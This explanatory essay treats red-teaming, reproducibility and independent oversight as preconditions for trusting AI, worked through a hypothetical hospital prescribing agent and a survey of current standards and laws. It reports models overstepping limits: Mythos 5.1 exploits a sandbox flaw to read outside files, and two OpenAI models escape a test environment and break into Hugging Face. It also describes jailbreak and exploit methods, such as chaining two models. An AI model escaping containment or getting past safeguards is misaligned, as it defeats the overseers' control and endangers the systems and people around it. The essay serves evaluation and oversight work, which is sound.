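# Red-teaming, reproducibility and independent oversight as conditions for trusting AI in safety-relevant settings

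## Why should trust in an AI system depend on how it was tested?

Testing an AI system before use is a way to find out how it behaves and how it fails while nobody yet depends on it. Many researchers, regulators and professional bodies hold that where errors can cause serious harm, a system should be used only if testers have attacked it under a written plan, other people can check the results, and someone independent of the developer has oversight. These are preconditions for trust, which here means acting on what the system produces without redoing its work.

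A setting is safety-relevant when a wrong output can endanger life, health, property or the environment. *AI Red Teaming*, a post by Spring and Bawa for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, takes this list from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST defines safety as a property that a system has "under defined conditions", and distinguishes it from security, which is resistance to people who mean to do damage. On this definition, safety depends on how a model is used as well as on the model itself. The same language model could write birthday verses in one setting and adjust insulin doses in another, where an error could endanger a patient's health.

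A hospital might use an AI agent, which is a language model with access to tools that let it carry out a series of steps by itself. Each night the agent reads every patient's record, laboratory results and prescriptions, and proposes changes such as stopping a drug or halving a dose. In the morning a doctor approves or rejects each proposal, and on a busy ward there may be forty of them. If the agent overlooks a patient's failing kidneys and the doctor approves its proposal in a hurry, the patient gets a dose that their body cannot clear. This is a safety failure. If somebody tampers with a record so that the agent recommends the wrong drug, it is also a security failure, and the patient can be harmed just as badly.

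According to Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, Utah already allows tests of AI prescribing in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that lets companies try out products with the regulator's permission. The evidence lags behind. Ardic (2026) reviewed the field in *Clinical AI agents* and found mostly technical validation studies, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with rather little prospective testing, which follows real patients through routine care.

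### Red teaming and benchmarks

An evaluation is any structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a set of tasks and a scoring rule that stay the same for every system. A benchmark for the hospital agent might use 1,000 past cases for which a panel of pharmacists has agreed on the right change, and the score would be the share of cases the agent gets right.

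Red teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. When testing a medical agent, for example, a red team looks at how the agent handled the last case and then writes a harder one, perhaps with two drugs whose names look alike or a body weight in pounds where the agent expects kilograms. A benchmark estimates how often the agent errs on cases like those in its set, while red teaming tests whether someone can deliberately cause a serious error and how much effort that takes.

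Red-teaming and tests on fixed test sets can give different results for the same system. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes 38,961 attacks in which 324 crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with chatbots and tried to draw harmful replies from them. One of the safety measures tested was a prompt with fourteen sample dialogues showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The group's earlier work had found that prompt effective on fixed test sets, but the red team did not find chatbots with the prompt significantly harder to attack than chatbots without it.

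Language models can also carry out the attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions for a chatbot while a classifier labelled the replies as offensive or harmless. Half a million questions from a model with no special training drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. When the researchers trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, with a reward for offensive replies, the rate passed 40% in one version. About 78% of that version's questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what one would do if one were invisible. The chatbot was the same throughout, so an attack success rate, the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved, depends on the attacker as much as on the system.

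Red teaming has no settled definition. A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in collaboration with the developer. Spring and Bawa define it as third-party evaluation, which excludes the developer's own team. At a December 2024 workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, participants generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods and that no best practices for it existed. The broad definition is more useful because it leaves open who does the testing, and part of the disagreement is about whether that matters.

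### Where red teaming came from

The "red" in "red team" comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop simulation in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute that ran simulations for the US government, used red for the Soviet Union. Feffer and colleagues trace the US military's formal use of "red team" as far back as the 1960s. The practice of appointing an opponent is much older. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's book review *Friendly Fire* (2015) traces it to the 13th century, when the Catholic Church created the post of devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood.

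Computer security adopted red teaming in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for much the same work. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed red teaming for AI, but left open how much the skills of attackers overlap with those of people who build AI systems.

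Red teaming of language models took hold in 2022, with studies from DeepMind and Anthropic. Perez and colleagues cited as one motive Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company took down in 2016 after hostile users provoked it into posting racist and sexual tweets. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise, and the 2023 executive order mentioned red teaming eight times. That order is no longer in force, though *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) expects red teaming to appear in later regulation anyway.

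According to Majumdar and colleagues, AI red-teaming has lost part of the military practice it came from. Military red teams attacked the assumptions behind a plan before anyone carried it out, while AI red teams mostly attack a finished model. In the hospital, a team that attacks only the language model will not notice that the ordering software rounds doses up, or that the doctors on one ward approve everything.

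### Checking a result, and checking the right thing

Suppose the vendor runs its agent on 500 difficult cases and counts 30 dangerous proposals. The result is repeatable if the vendor's team runs the same test again and gets a consistent number, such as 29 or 32. It is reproducible if another team, such as the hospital's own staff, runs the test with the vendor's cases, prompts, settings and scoring rules and gets a consistent number. It is replicable if another team tests the same claim with its own materials and reaches a consistent result. For example, a second hospital could write new cases from its own patients and have its own pharmacists score them.

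*Artifact Review and Badging*, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), defines the three words along these lines. ACM is a learned society that awards badges to papers whose results have held up under such checks. With *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), it swapped its meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" to agree with other sciences, so an earlier computing paper may use them the other way round. ACM asks for results to agree within a stated precision, which matters for AI because the same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions.

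Repeating a test exposes a result that was due to luck. Reproducing it exposes errors in how the vendor ran or reported the test, and replicating it can expose a choice of test cases that favored the system.

A reproducible result can still be wrong. If a hospital scale reads two kilograms too heavy, a toddler who weighs 10 kilograms will register as 12. A repeat weighing, a second nurse and a second scale from the same faulty batch will all give 12 too, and a dose based on that weight will be a fifth too high. The readings are consistent but lack validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. Finding the error requires a comparison with something independent of the faulty scales, such as a known weight.

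The 500 cases can fail in the same way. If every case has a complete and tidy record, the vendor and the hospital can agree exactly on a result that is a poor guide to how the system performs on a ward where half the patients' weights are missing.

A real danger can also be difficult to reproduce on demand. In 1986, software flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. Spring and Bawa explain that the fault was a race condition, an error that occurs only when operations happen in the wrong order, and that such errors are often hard to reproduce. A tester who tried for an afternoon and failed to reproduce the fault would not have shown that the machine was safe.

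### The argument for preconditions

Laid out in steps, the case goes like this:

1. How far people rely on a system should depend on the evidence that it is safe for that use.
2. Ordinary tests miss failures that a determined attacker would find.
3. Developers have an interest in good results.
4. Evidence that nobody else can check is weak, and weaker still when it comes from someone with an interest in it.
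5. So adversarial testing, checkable results and independent oversight should come before reliance, wherever errors can cause serious harm.

Few people in medicine would dispute that reliance on an AI system should depend on evidence, but it is harder to say what counts as evidence. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports that the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for agentic AI in October 2026, under which such systems must earn clinical authority through evidence. A score on 500 test cases describes only those cases. To apply it to next year's patients, a hospital has to know what the protocol (the written plan of the test) covered, whether the score is comparable with a rival product's, and how uncertain it is. The AMA still lists standards for evaluating and validating clinical decision tools among the things it intends to help establish (AMA, *With AI increasingly part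 of care, transparency and quality are musts*). If red-team results prove too vague or too noisy to distinguish a safe agent from a dangerous one, a hospital could meet the demand for evidence and still learn very little about whether its agent is safe.

The case for attacking a system as well as scoring it rests on findings like that of Ganguli and colleagues, in which a fix that did well on fixed tests did little against human attackers. However, as CSET points out, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. A hospital would most like to hear that the red team found nothing, but that result is the hardest to interpret, and the case for basing trust on red teaming depends on it being informative. Feffer and colleagues go further and say that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater".

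*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* describes "enormous financial, reputational, and regulatory incentives" for developers to make AI tools safe, and adds that the first company to tame its products could capture the market. These incentives encourage developers to make their systems safe, but also to make them look safe, and a system can look safer than it is when its failures are rare or hard to trace. If a frail patient dies after a wrong dose, for example, the death may be attributed to the illness. A milder example of a developer's interest in the results came in October 2026, when the clinical AI company Doximity released research in which general-purpose AI models made many dosing errors and Doximity's own dose-checking tool did better. Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, presents the release as a move to stand out against larger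 competitors. The finding may well be correct, but a hospital would still want someone who sells neither product to run the comparison. This helps only if the outside evaluator doesn't share the developer's interest, and an evaluator who needs the developer's permission or money may share it.

Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, most of them by AI companies. The organisers published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they found in three exercises and released the full set of attacks in only one, which limits what outsiders can check. There are good reasons for secrecy, because other people could use a published attack. An inspector could still check the results by seeing the materials in confidence, but laws and standards determine whether a developer has to allow this. Such checks also depend on a second team with full access getting the same answer. If evaluations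 of AI systems vary from run to run for unknown reasons, access will not settle disputes about the results.

Independent oversight has wide support in principle. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey in which 98% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that laboratories working towards artificial general intelligence should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. But whoever commissions a test usually chooses the tester, sets the terms and pays for the work. Aviation, finance and other industries have long used contracted oversight of this kind, and the argument for making oversight a condition for trusting AI depends on how well it has worked there, more than supporters tend to say. If contracted checkers mostly end up serving the organisations they check, requiring them adds little besides paperwork.

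In December 2025, John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asked whether regulation should come before or after trying AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI is 'happening now'*. He said too much regulation reduces action, while too little could harm patients. Some evidence comes only from use, which is why sandboxes like Utah's exist, and Mesko would let the AI's autonomy grow as far as evidence and safeguards justify. Waiting can also harm patients. A hospital that holds the agent back for a year of tests leaves its patients exposed to busy doctors' mistakes during that year, and with as few prospective studies as Ardic found, it has little evidence for judging whether the agent would have made more mistakes or fewer.

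## What does a red-team protocol specify?

Suppose the hospital hires a red team to attack its agent before any patient depends on it, and two weeks later the team reports that the agent made nine dangerous proposals. The hospital can't do much with that number until it knows which version the team attacked, how long the team tried and what counted as dangerous. The team has to settle these details in the protocol before it starts, because people who define failure afterwards can pick a definition that suits the results.

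### How the early exercises differed

Few of the early exercises had a plan of this kind that outsiders could read. Feffer and colleagues examined six of them: the tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, plus the DEF CON event. For each, they asked what the system was, who evaluated it, what the findings led to, and who might cause harm, with what resources and towards what goal (the threat model). They also classified 104 research papers and read the public comments that NIST had received on red teaming. They relied on published reports and news stories for the six cases, so the study covers what organisations disclosed, which may be less than what they did.

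The six exercises had little in common. Some had a specific aim, such as finding risks to national security, but more looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Some teams attacked the model in a single round, and others worked in several rounds, using each to decide where to look next. Experts sometimes got a version of the model without safeguards. Crowdworkers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two companies kept testing for six or seven months before release. All six found problematic behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, and none led to a decision to withhold the model.

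Some testers who were short of time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harms that were harder to produce may have gone untested. The research papers were also uneven in the harms they covered. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that are unacceptable in any setting, such as leaks of private data.

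Red-teaming practice has since developed, but there is still no agreed form for a protocol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the developer's public report on the model and its tests, gives the hours one outside team spent, the number of requests it sent and what became of each apparent success. NIST has run a pilot with separate instructions for three kinds of test, and in September 2026 it published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an article from the AI Research Center (TAIRC), recommends borrowing from a 2008 NIST guide to security testing, in which the parties sign a document of permissions and limits before any attack begins.

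### Exploration and measurement

A red-team protocol specifies whether the team is exploring, which means looking for failures that nobody has thought of, or measuring, which means estimating how often a known kind of failure occurs. This choice affects most of the others in the protocol.

An explorer should be free to follow a hunch. If a pharmacist notices that the agent mishandles a record with no body weight, it makes sense to write more records like it that same afternoon. Suppose the pharmacist writes 40, and the agent proposes a dangerous dose in 12. That 30% failure rate describes cases the pharmacist chose because the agent had already failed on a similar one. If 2% of the hospital's patients have no recorded weight, and the 40 cases resemble theirs, the fault would endanger about 0.6% of patients (0.30 × 0.02).

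Testers who are measuring a failure rate don't have this freedom. They draw the cases before they see any results, treat every case alike and count the failures. A random sample of 500 patients gives a fair estimate of the overall rate, but it often misses rare faults. If a fault affects one patient in 2,000, the chance that the sample contains no such patient is (1 − 1/2000)^500, or about 78%. A tester who suspects the fault can write a test case for it in five minutes.

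Exploratory red-teaming can show what to measure. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the testing of GPT-4o, a model that can speak. Testers found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when answering. OpenAI then built easily repeatable evaluations that detect any departure from the preset voices.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a NIST pilot that separated model testing, red teaming and field testing. Five organisations submitted seven applications, which planned meals, planned trips or answered questions about television series without giving away the plot. These tasks were harmless stand-ins, with a plot twist, for example, representing private or dangerous information. In model testing, NIST gave each application three to eight fixed prompts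 to check that it could do its task. In red teaming, 51 people tried to make the applications break their rules. In field testing, people used the applications for their own purposes, such as planning a meal around an allergy.

NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
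| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications, since each had a different task. Within each row, however, the worst score comes from a different kind of test. A team that ran only the fixed prompts would have found little wrong with the trip planner. Some of the gap may be noise, because each task had so few prompts. The scores also combine experts' labels with testers' opinions, so they are not failure rates.

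### The system, the threat and the testers

A red-team protocol should specify which version of a model is tested and with which safeguards, so that readers don't mistake a result about one product for a result about another. Anthropic, for example, sells the same model as Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, and as Claude Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in 245 of 250 trials. Outside testers who attacked Fable 5.1 got no complete exploit from it alone.

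The stage of development matters for the same reason. Ahmad and colleagues list four points at which testers can get a system: before it has safeguards, with some of them, with nearly all of them, and after release. An early test shows what the model could do if its safeguards failed, but the findings may be out of date by launch. Only the released system fully matches what users will get, including account monitoring, but by then people are already using it.

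Researchers also make different assumptions about what an attacker can do. Feffer and colleagues found papers that assumed an attacker who could only type prompts, and others that assumed one who could corrupt the training data. A system may withstand one and fail against the other, so "it resisted attack" means little without knowing the threat model. In the hospital, a tired clerk and an employee with a grudge could both put a wrong weight into a record. The clerk's errors will mostly be ones a doctor might spot, such as a missing digit, while the employee will pick a number that looks right.

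The choice of testers should follow from the threat model. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized fields such as natural science and cybersecurity, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it gave more weight to experience with misinformation and bias. A security expert with no medical training may see nothing wrong with a fluent proposal to halve a dose. Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to grow because judging the risk of an answer takes more knowledge as models become more capable. They also note that outside testers often have research or business interests and benefit from early access to a model, which is a reason to record those interests.

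A red-team protocol specifies the testers' access, meaning what they can see and do. Testers can send thousands of prompts through a programming interface, while the finished product shows them what a user would see. A team that could reach only an agent's chat window, and not the records the agent reads, has not tested whether a false record can mislead it. If the protocol does not state what access the testers had, a reader cannot tell whether they found no failures because the system is strong or because they never reached its weak part.

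### Budget, success and severity

A protocol needs to specify how much time and how many attempts the red team gets, because failing to break a system after a month is stronger evidence than failing after an afternoon. Trajectory Labs, one of the outside firms that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests. Another, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts. Feffer and colleagues suggest asking whether the testers' resources match the real adversary's. Seventy-four hours is under two working weeks for one person, and a criminal group could easily spend more.

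Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks, but the number that count as successes depends on the success criterion. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that Fable 5.1 had done only what company policy permits. In one case it had found and repaired a flaw. In the other ten it had given some help, and four of these cases ended in a working exploit after a second, weaker model supplied the critical parts. The testers had no successes if Fable 5.1 must produce the exploit alone, and four if it need only help to build it. The second criterion reflects that a real attacker is free to use two models. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as much without Fable's help, which would make zero the fairer figure, but this is a prediction and not a test result.

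Under NIST's criterion for ARIA, an application broke its rules if it released forbidden content or withheld permitted content, so it could not get a perfect score by refusing everything. Even with written rules, the people labelling the conversations could not always tell whether an application had broken them. Their raw labels recorded 185 violations, 445 cases without one and 111 in which they were unable to tell.

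Protocols grade the severity of failures because a simple count would give a rude reply the same weight as a fatal dose. The lack of an agreed scale had serious consequences in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and had it identify several software flaws. The US government responded with export controls on 12 June, three days after the model's release. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. In Anthropic's own tests, many weaker models found the same flaws. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but it accepted that the bypass worked. It disputed how serious the bypass was, and the two sides had no common scale for judging that.

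Anthropic has worked with other companies to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily someone could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. Reviewers may raise that level but not lower it, which makes it harder for a developer to understate a problem, although whoever assigns the four scores can still set them too low.

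The grade also depends on when the jailbreak is found. A jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because scanners now detect that flaw.

### Stopping, records and repairs

A red-team protocol needs to specify in advance when testing ends. An agent that fails on 5% of cases in the long run still has a 13% chance of passing all of the first 40 (0.95^40), and without a fixed end, a team that wants a good result could stop there and report a perfect score.

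Testers also need to know when to stop a test immediately. While an outside partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed-off environment for the test, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. In a hospital, a similar escape could give a test agent access to real patients' prescriptions. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* recommends naming a person with the authority to halt the test, since otherwise the decision falls to whoever is running it at the time.

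Logs let other people check a finding. A screenshot of a dangerous proposal leaves out the settings, the earlier steps and the number of tries it took. OpenAI asks testers to record the whole exchange, the kind of risk, how serious they think it is and why. NIST asked its red teamers how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. If a team logs only its successes, nobody can calculate the success rate.

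The protocol should also name who receives the findings, including someone who can act on them. Feffer and colleagues point out that, because of conflicting interests, a company's own red team may never recommend blocking a release, while an outside team might recommend it but could not enforce it. Where secrecy is justified, the full record can go to a few named people and a summary to everyone else.

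Repairs also need testing. Feffer and colleagues found that most of the vulnerabilities that researchers had reported to developers persisted. In a rare exception, OpenAI made ChatGPT less likely to leak its training data, but only after the researchers had published their findings, 90 days after first telling the company. Anthropic reacted faster in 2026. Within weeks of the Amazon report, it had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests, which a retest using only attacks would not have revealed.

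Red teams need to try new attacks as well as repeat old ones, because a developer can block the exact prompts in a report without fixing the underlying weakness. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated red teaming. In OpenAI's tests with a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

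### People and programs as attackers

In the red-teaming research that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, only 20 of the 104 papers relied on people alone to write and check attacks, while 42 had AI models do part of this work. OpenAI used both people and AI models to test DALL-E 3. Human testers found gaps, GPT-4 wrote many more prompts like theirs, and a classifier checked whether the system refused or rewrote each one.

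An automated red-team test has the advantage of being repeatable. In Anthropic's version, a language model without safeguards acts as a human red teamer. It gets 400 calls to the model under attack and can return to an earlier point to try something else. Each task has a concrete goal, and a separate check confirms whether the attacker reached it. Anthropic runs the attacker against each model eight times under the same conditions, which human testers could not do because they would remember what had worked on the previous model. Anthropic changed the test for the Fable 5.1 report by removing two tasks, adding seven and replacing a grader. It then reran the test on three older models so that the scores would be comparable.

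Human testers are better than automated attackers at changing how an attack is set up. The Trajectory Labs testers found their four exploits through extensive manual work and by bringing in a second model, which is the kind of change that a program with a fixed set-up cannot make. An automated attacker from the firm Gray Swan got useful information for 2 of 200 harmful or borderline questions and found no working exploit in 24 other scenarios. The tasks were different, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

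Human and automated attackers both keep repeating what works. Crowdworkers went back to the easy harms, and the question-writing model that Perez and colleagues trained kept producing questions about being invisible. Manual work can also distress testers, who may spend days with disturbing material, and Ahmad and colleagues recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental health support. It is reasonable to use people for exploration and programs for measurement and retests, with people checking a share of the programs' verdicts.

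### A protocol for the hospital agent

For the agent that reviews prescriptions each night, a one-page protocol could look like this:

| Item | What the hospital and the testers agree |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the agent may propose changes on two wards for three months. The chief pharmacist decides. |
| System | A named version of the agent with its prompts and tools, the ordering software and the doctors' approval screen. Nobody changes any of them during the test, which runs on a copy with no link to live patients. |
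| Threat model | Untidy records (missing weights, mixed units, old laboratory results), and one employee with an ordinary login who alters a record to cause harm. Break-ins from outside are out of scope. |
| Testers | Two pharmacists, a ward doctor and a security tester, none of them paid by the vendor. Two other pharmacists do the scoring. |
| Access | The screens and permissions of ward staff, plus the agent's activity log. |
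| Exploration | Ten working days and at most 2,000 runs. Testers follow any lead within the threat model. |
| Measurement | 600 patient-nights drawn at random from last year's records, gaps included, with one run on each. |
| Approval step | Ten simulated mornings. Each time, a doctor reviews forty proposals, including two dangerous ones that the testers have planted. |
| Failure | A proposal that would harm the patient if a doctor approved it, or silence where the patient needed a change. The scorers judge separately, and a third pharmacist settles disagreements. |
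| Severity | 1: extra monitoring. 2: temporary harm. 3: lasting harm. 4: possible death. Grades 1 to 3 go up by one if a hurried doctor would probably miss the error. |
| Stopping | The test ends when the budget runs out, whatever the results. The security tester halts it if the agent reaches a live record. |
| Logs | Every run, successful attack or not, with the record, settings, output and score. |
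| Findings | The chief pharmacist gets everything, and hears of any grade 4 failure the same day. The vendor gets the failures from exploration but not the 600 cases. |
| Retest | After any fix or update: all earlier failures, a new random sample and two days of fresh attacks. |

A red-team protocol has to keep the results of exploration and measurement separate. If the explorers find 25 dangerous proposals in 2,000 runs, nobody should report 1.25% as the agent's failure rate, because the testers were deliberately looking for failures. The vendor doesn't see the 600 measurement cases because it could tune the agent to them.

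A failure rate also needs a baseline. The hospital knows what its doctors did on the same 600 nights, so the scorers can judge those decisions too, in the same format and without knowing which are the agent's. The chief pharmacist could decide in advance to refuse the agent if any grade 4 failure remains unrepaired, or if its decisions are more dangerous than the doctors'. At five minutes per judgement, two scorers would need 200 hours in total to judge both sets of decisions. A small hospital that can't spare the time could test only doses for patients with failing kidneys, as long as it then relies on the agent for nothing else.

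The vendor's case for safety rests on a doctor catching the agent's mistakes, so the simulated mornings are relevant even though the vendor may object that they test the doctors and not its product. If doctors approve eight of the twenty planted proposals, the hospital should know that before the trial starts.

The retest is the hardest item to enforce. A vendor can update its model overnight, leaving the hospital with test results for a system it no longer uses. The hospital may have no way of noticing, so before it pays for any testing, it should have the purchase contract require advance notice of updates.

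## What do current standards and laws require?

The hospital has to write its terms into a contract because few laws require the vendor to accept them. Governments and standards bodies have published a lot about testing AI since 2024, but most of it is voluntary. The binding rules apply mainly to companies that develop the largest general-purpose models, and the vendor of a prescription agent has usually built its product on somebody else's model.

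### Voluntary guidance

In January 2026 NIST released AI 800-2, a draft on benchmarks that software can run and score automatically. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three groups of practices: choosing a benchmark that suits the purpose of the test, running it, and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March. NIST does not seem to have published a final version, and a guide that the US and its partners published in July still linked to the January draft.

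The draft deals mainly with what a model can do. In *NIST benchmark reliability*, researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to make reliability a separate objective. Accuracy is an average, so an agent can score well even if, given the same record, it halves a dose correctly one day and incorrectly the next.

The July guide is *Best Practice*, written by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins institutes from nine countries and the EU. It is for third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer that test its systems. *Best Practice* advises them to decide what they want to measure before they start, explain why the chosen benchmark measures it, and write a protocol. It also advises them to work on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and to record every change they make to the prompts.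 Where software does the scoring, the guide recommends comparing the results with human scores on a representative sample.

The guide leaves out red teaming, tests of agents, tests that need expert judgement, studies of how much AI helps a person do something, and the interpretation of results. International guidance is most complete for automated tests, which are the easiest to run. The Network sensibly started with these because new evaluators will probably run them first, but the hospital's agent falls under three of the exclusions.

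Other drafts cover some of the gaps. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method that organisations can use to assemble their own assessments of any type of AI, including agents. Comments on it closed in October. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) covers how to measure what people can do with a model that they could not do without it (SI is short for "super intelligence"). Its comment period runs from 24 November to 22 February 2027.

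Advice on reporting is more developed. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's post in a series by Network members, asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents. It also asks for the system's version and settings, the version and prompt of any model used as a judge, the uncertainty of the score, and the evaluator's relationship with the developer. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* is a separate report on uncertainty in scores. A report on the hospital's agent that met all these requests would let another hospital judge whether the result applied to its own wards.

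STREAM is a narrower standard that covers how developers report tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues published it in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It comes with a three-page template for developers, which readers can also use to see what a report has left out.

### The EU's rules for large models

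Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computation. Providers must also evaluate these models with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

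Article 55 does not define a good protocol. The Code of Practice gives more detail, and companies may sign it to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, explains in its *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) that providers may also show compliance in other ways. Meta declined to sign in 2025 but must still comply with Article 55.

Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it is true of the test itself and doesn't come from, say, a bug in the scoring software. It is externally valid if it carries over to real conditions. A test of the hospital's agent on 500 complete and tidy records could be internally valid but not externally valid. European regulators have thus put much of what researchers mean by a checkable result into a legal instrument.

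Signatories also commit to giving independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with few safeguards, unless a similarly safe model is available to them. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith, and normally to let them publish within 30 business days. The Code also requires outside evaluation before release, unless the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

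These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and have a model taken off the market (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover (€300 million on a turnover of €10 billion) or €15 million. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

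Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may evaluate a model when the provider's documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, but it does not test every model. It would struggle to do more, because its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

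Separate rules on the Commission's access to models entered into force on 10 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). The March draft gave the Commission access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the computers it runs on, and everything the provider's employees can reach. The Commission could also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what it was testing. Uuk (2026) welcomed these powers in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, but pointed out that the draft did not require the Commission to publish its findings. Under rules like these, the Commission could determine whether a model complies without a hospital that relies on the model being able to see the reasons.

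The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which would cover the hospital's agent most directly, do not apply yet. They require technical documentation, human oversight and tested accuracy, among other things. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and the new dates, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), are December 2027 for certain systems and August 2028 for AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

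### State and federal rules in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part.

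A developer could truthfully report that no third party took part and still comply. It may also redact text to protect trade secrets or public safety if it describes and justifies the redactions as far as it can and keeps the full version for five years. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This definition would probably not cover an agent that harmed one patient a week in each of a hundred hospitals.

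New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. When the governor signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislature had agreed to amendments that rebuilt it on the model of California's law, which has no such record-keeping requirement. The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

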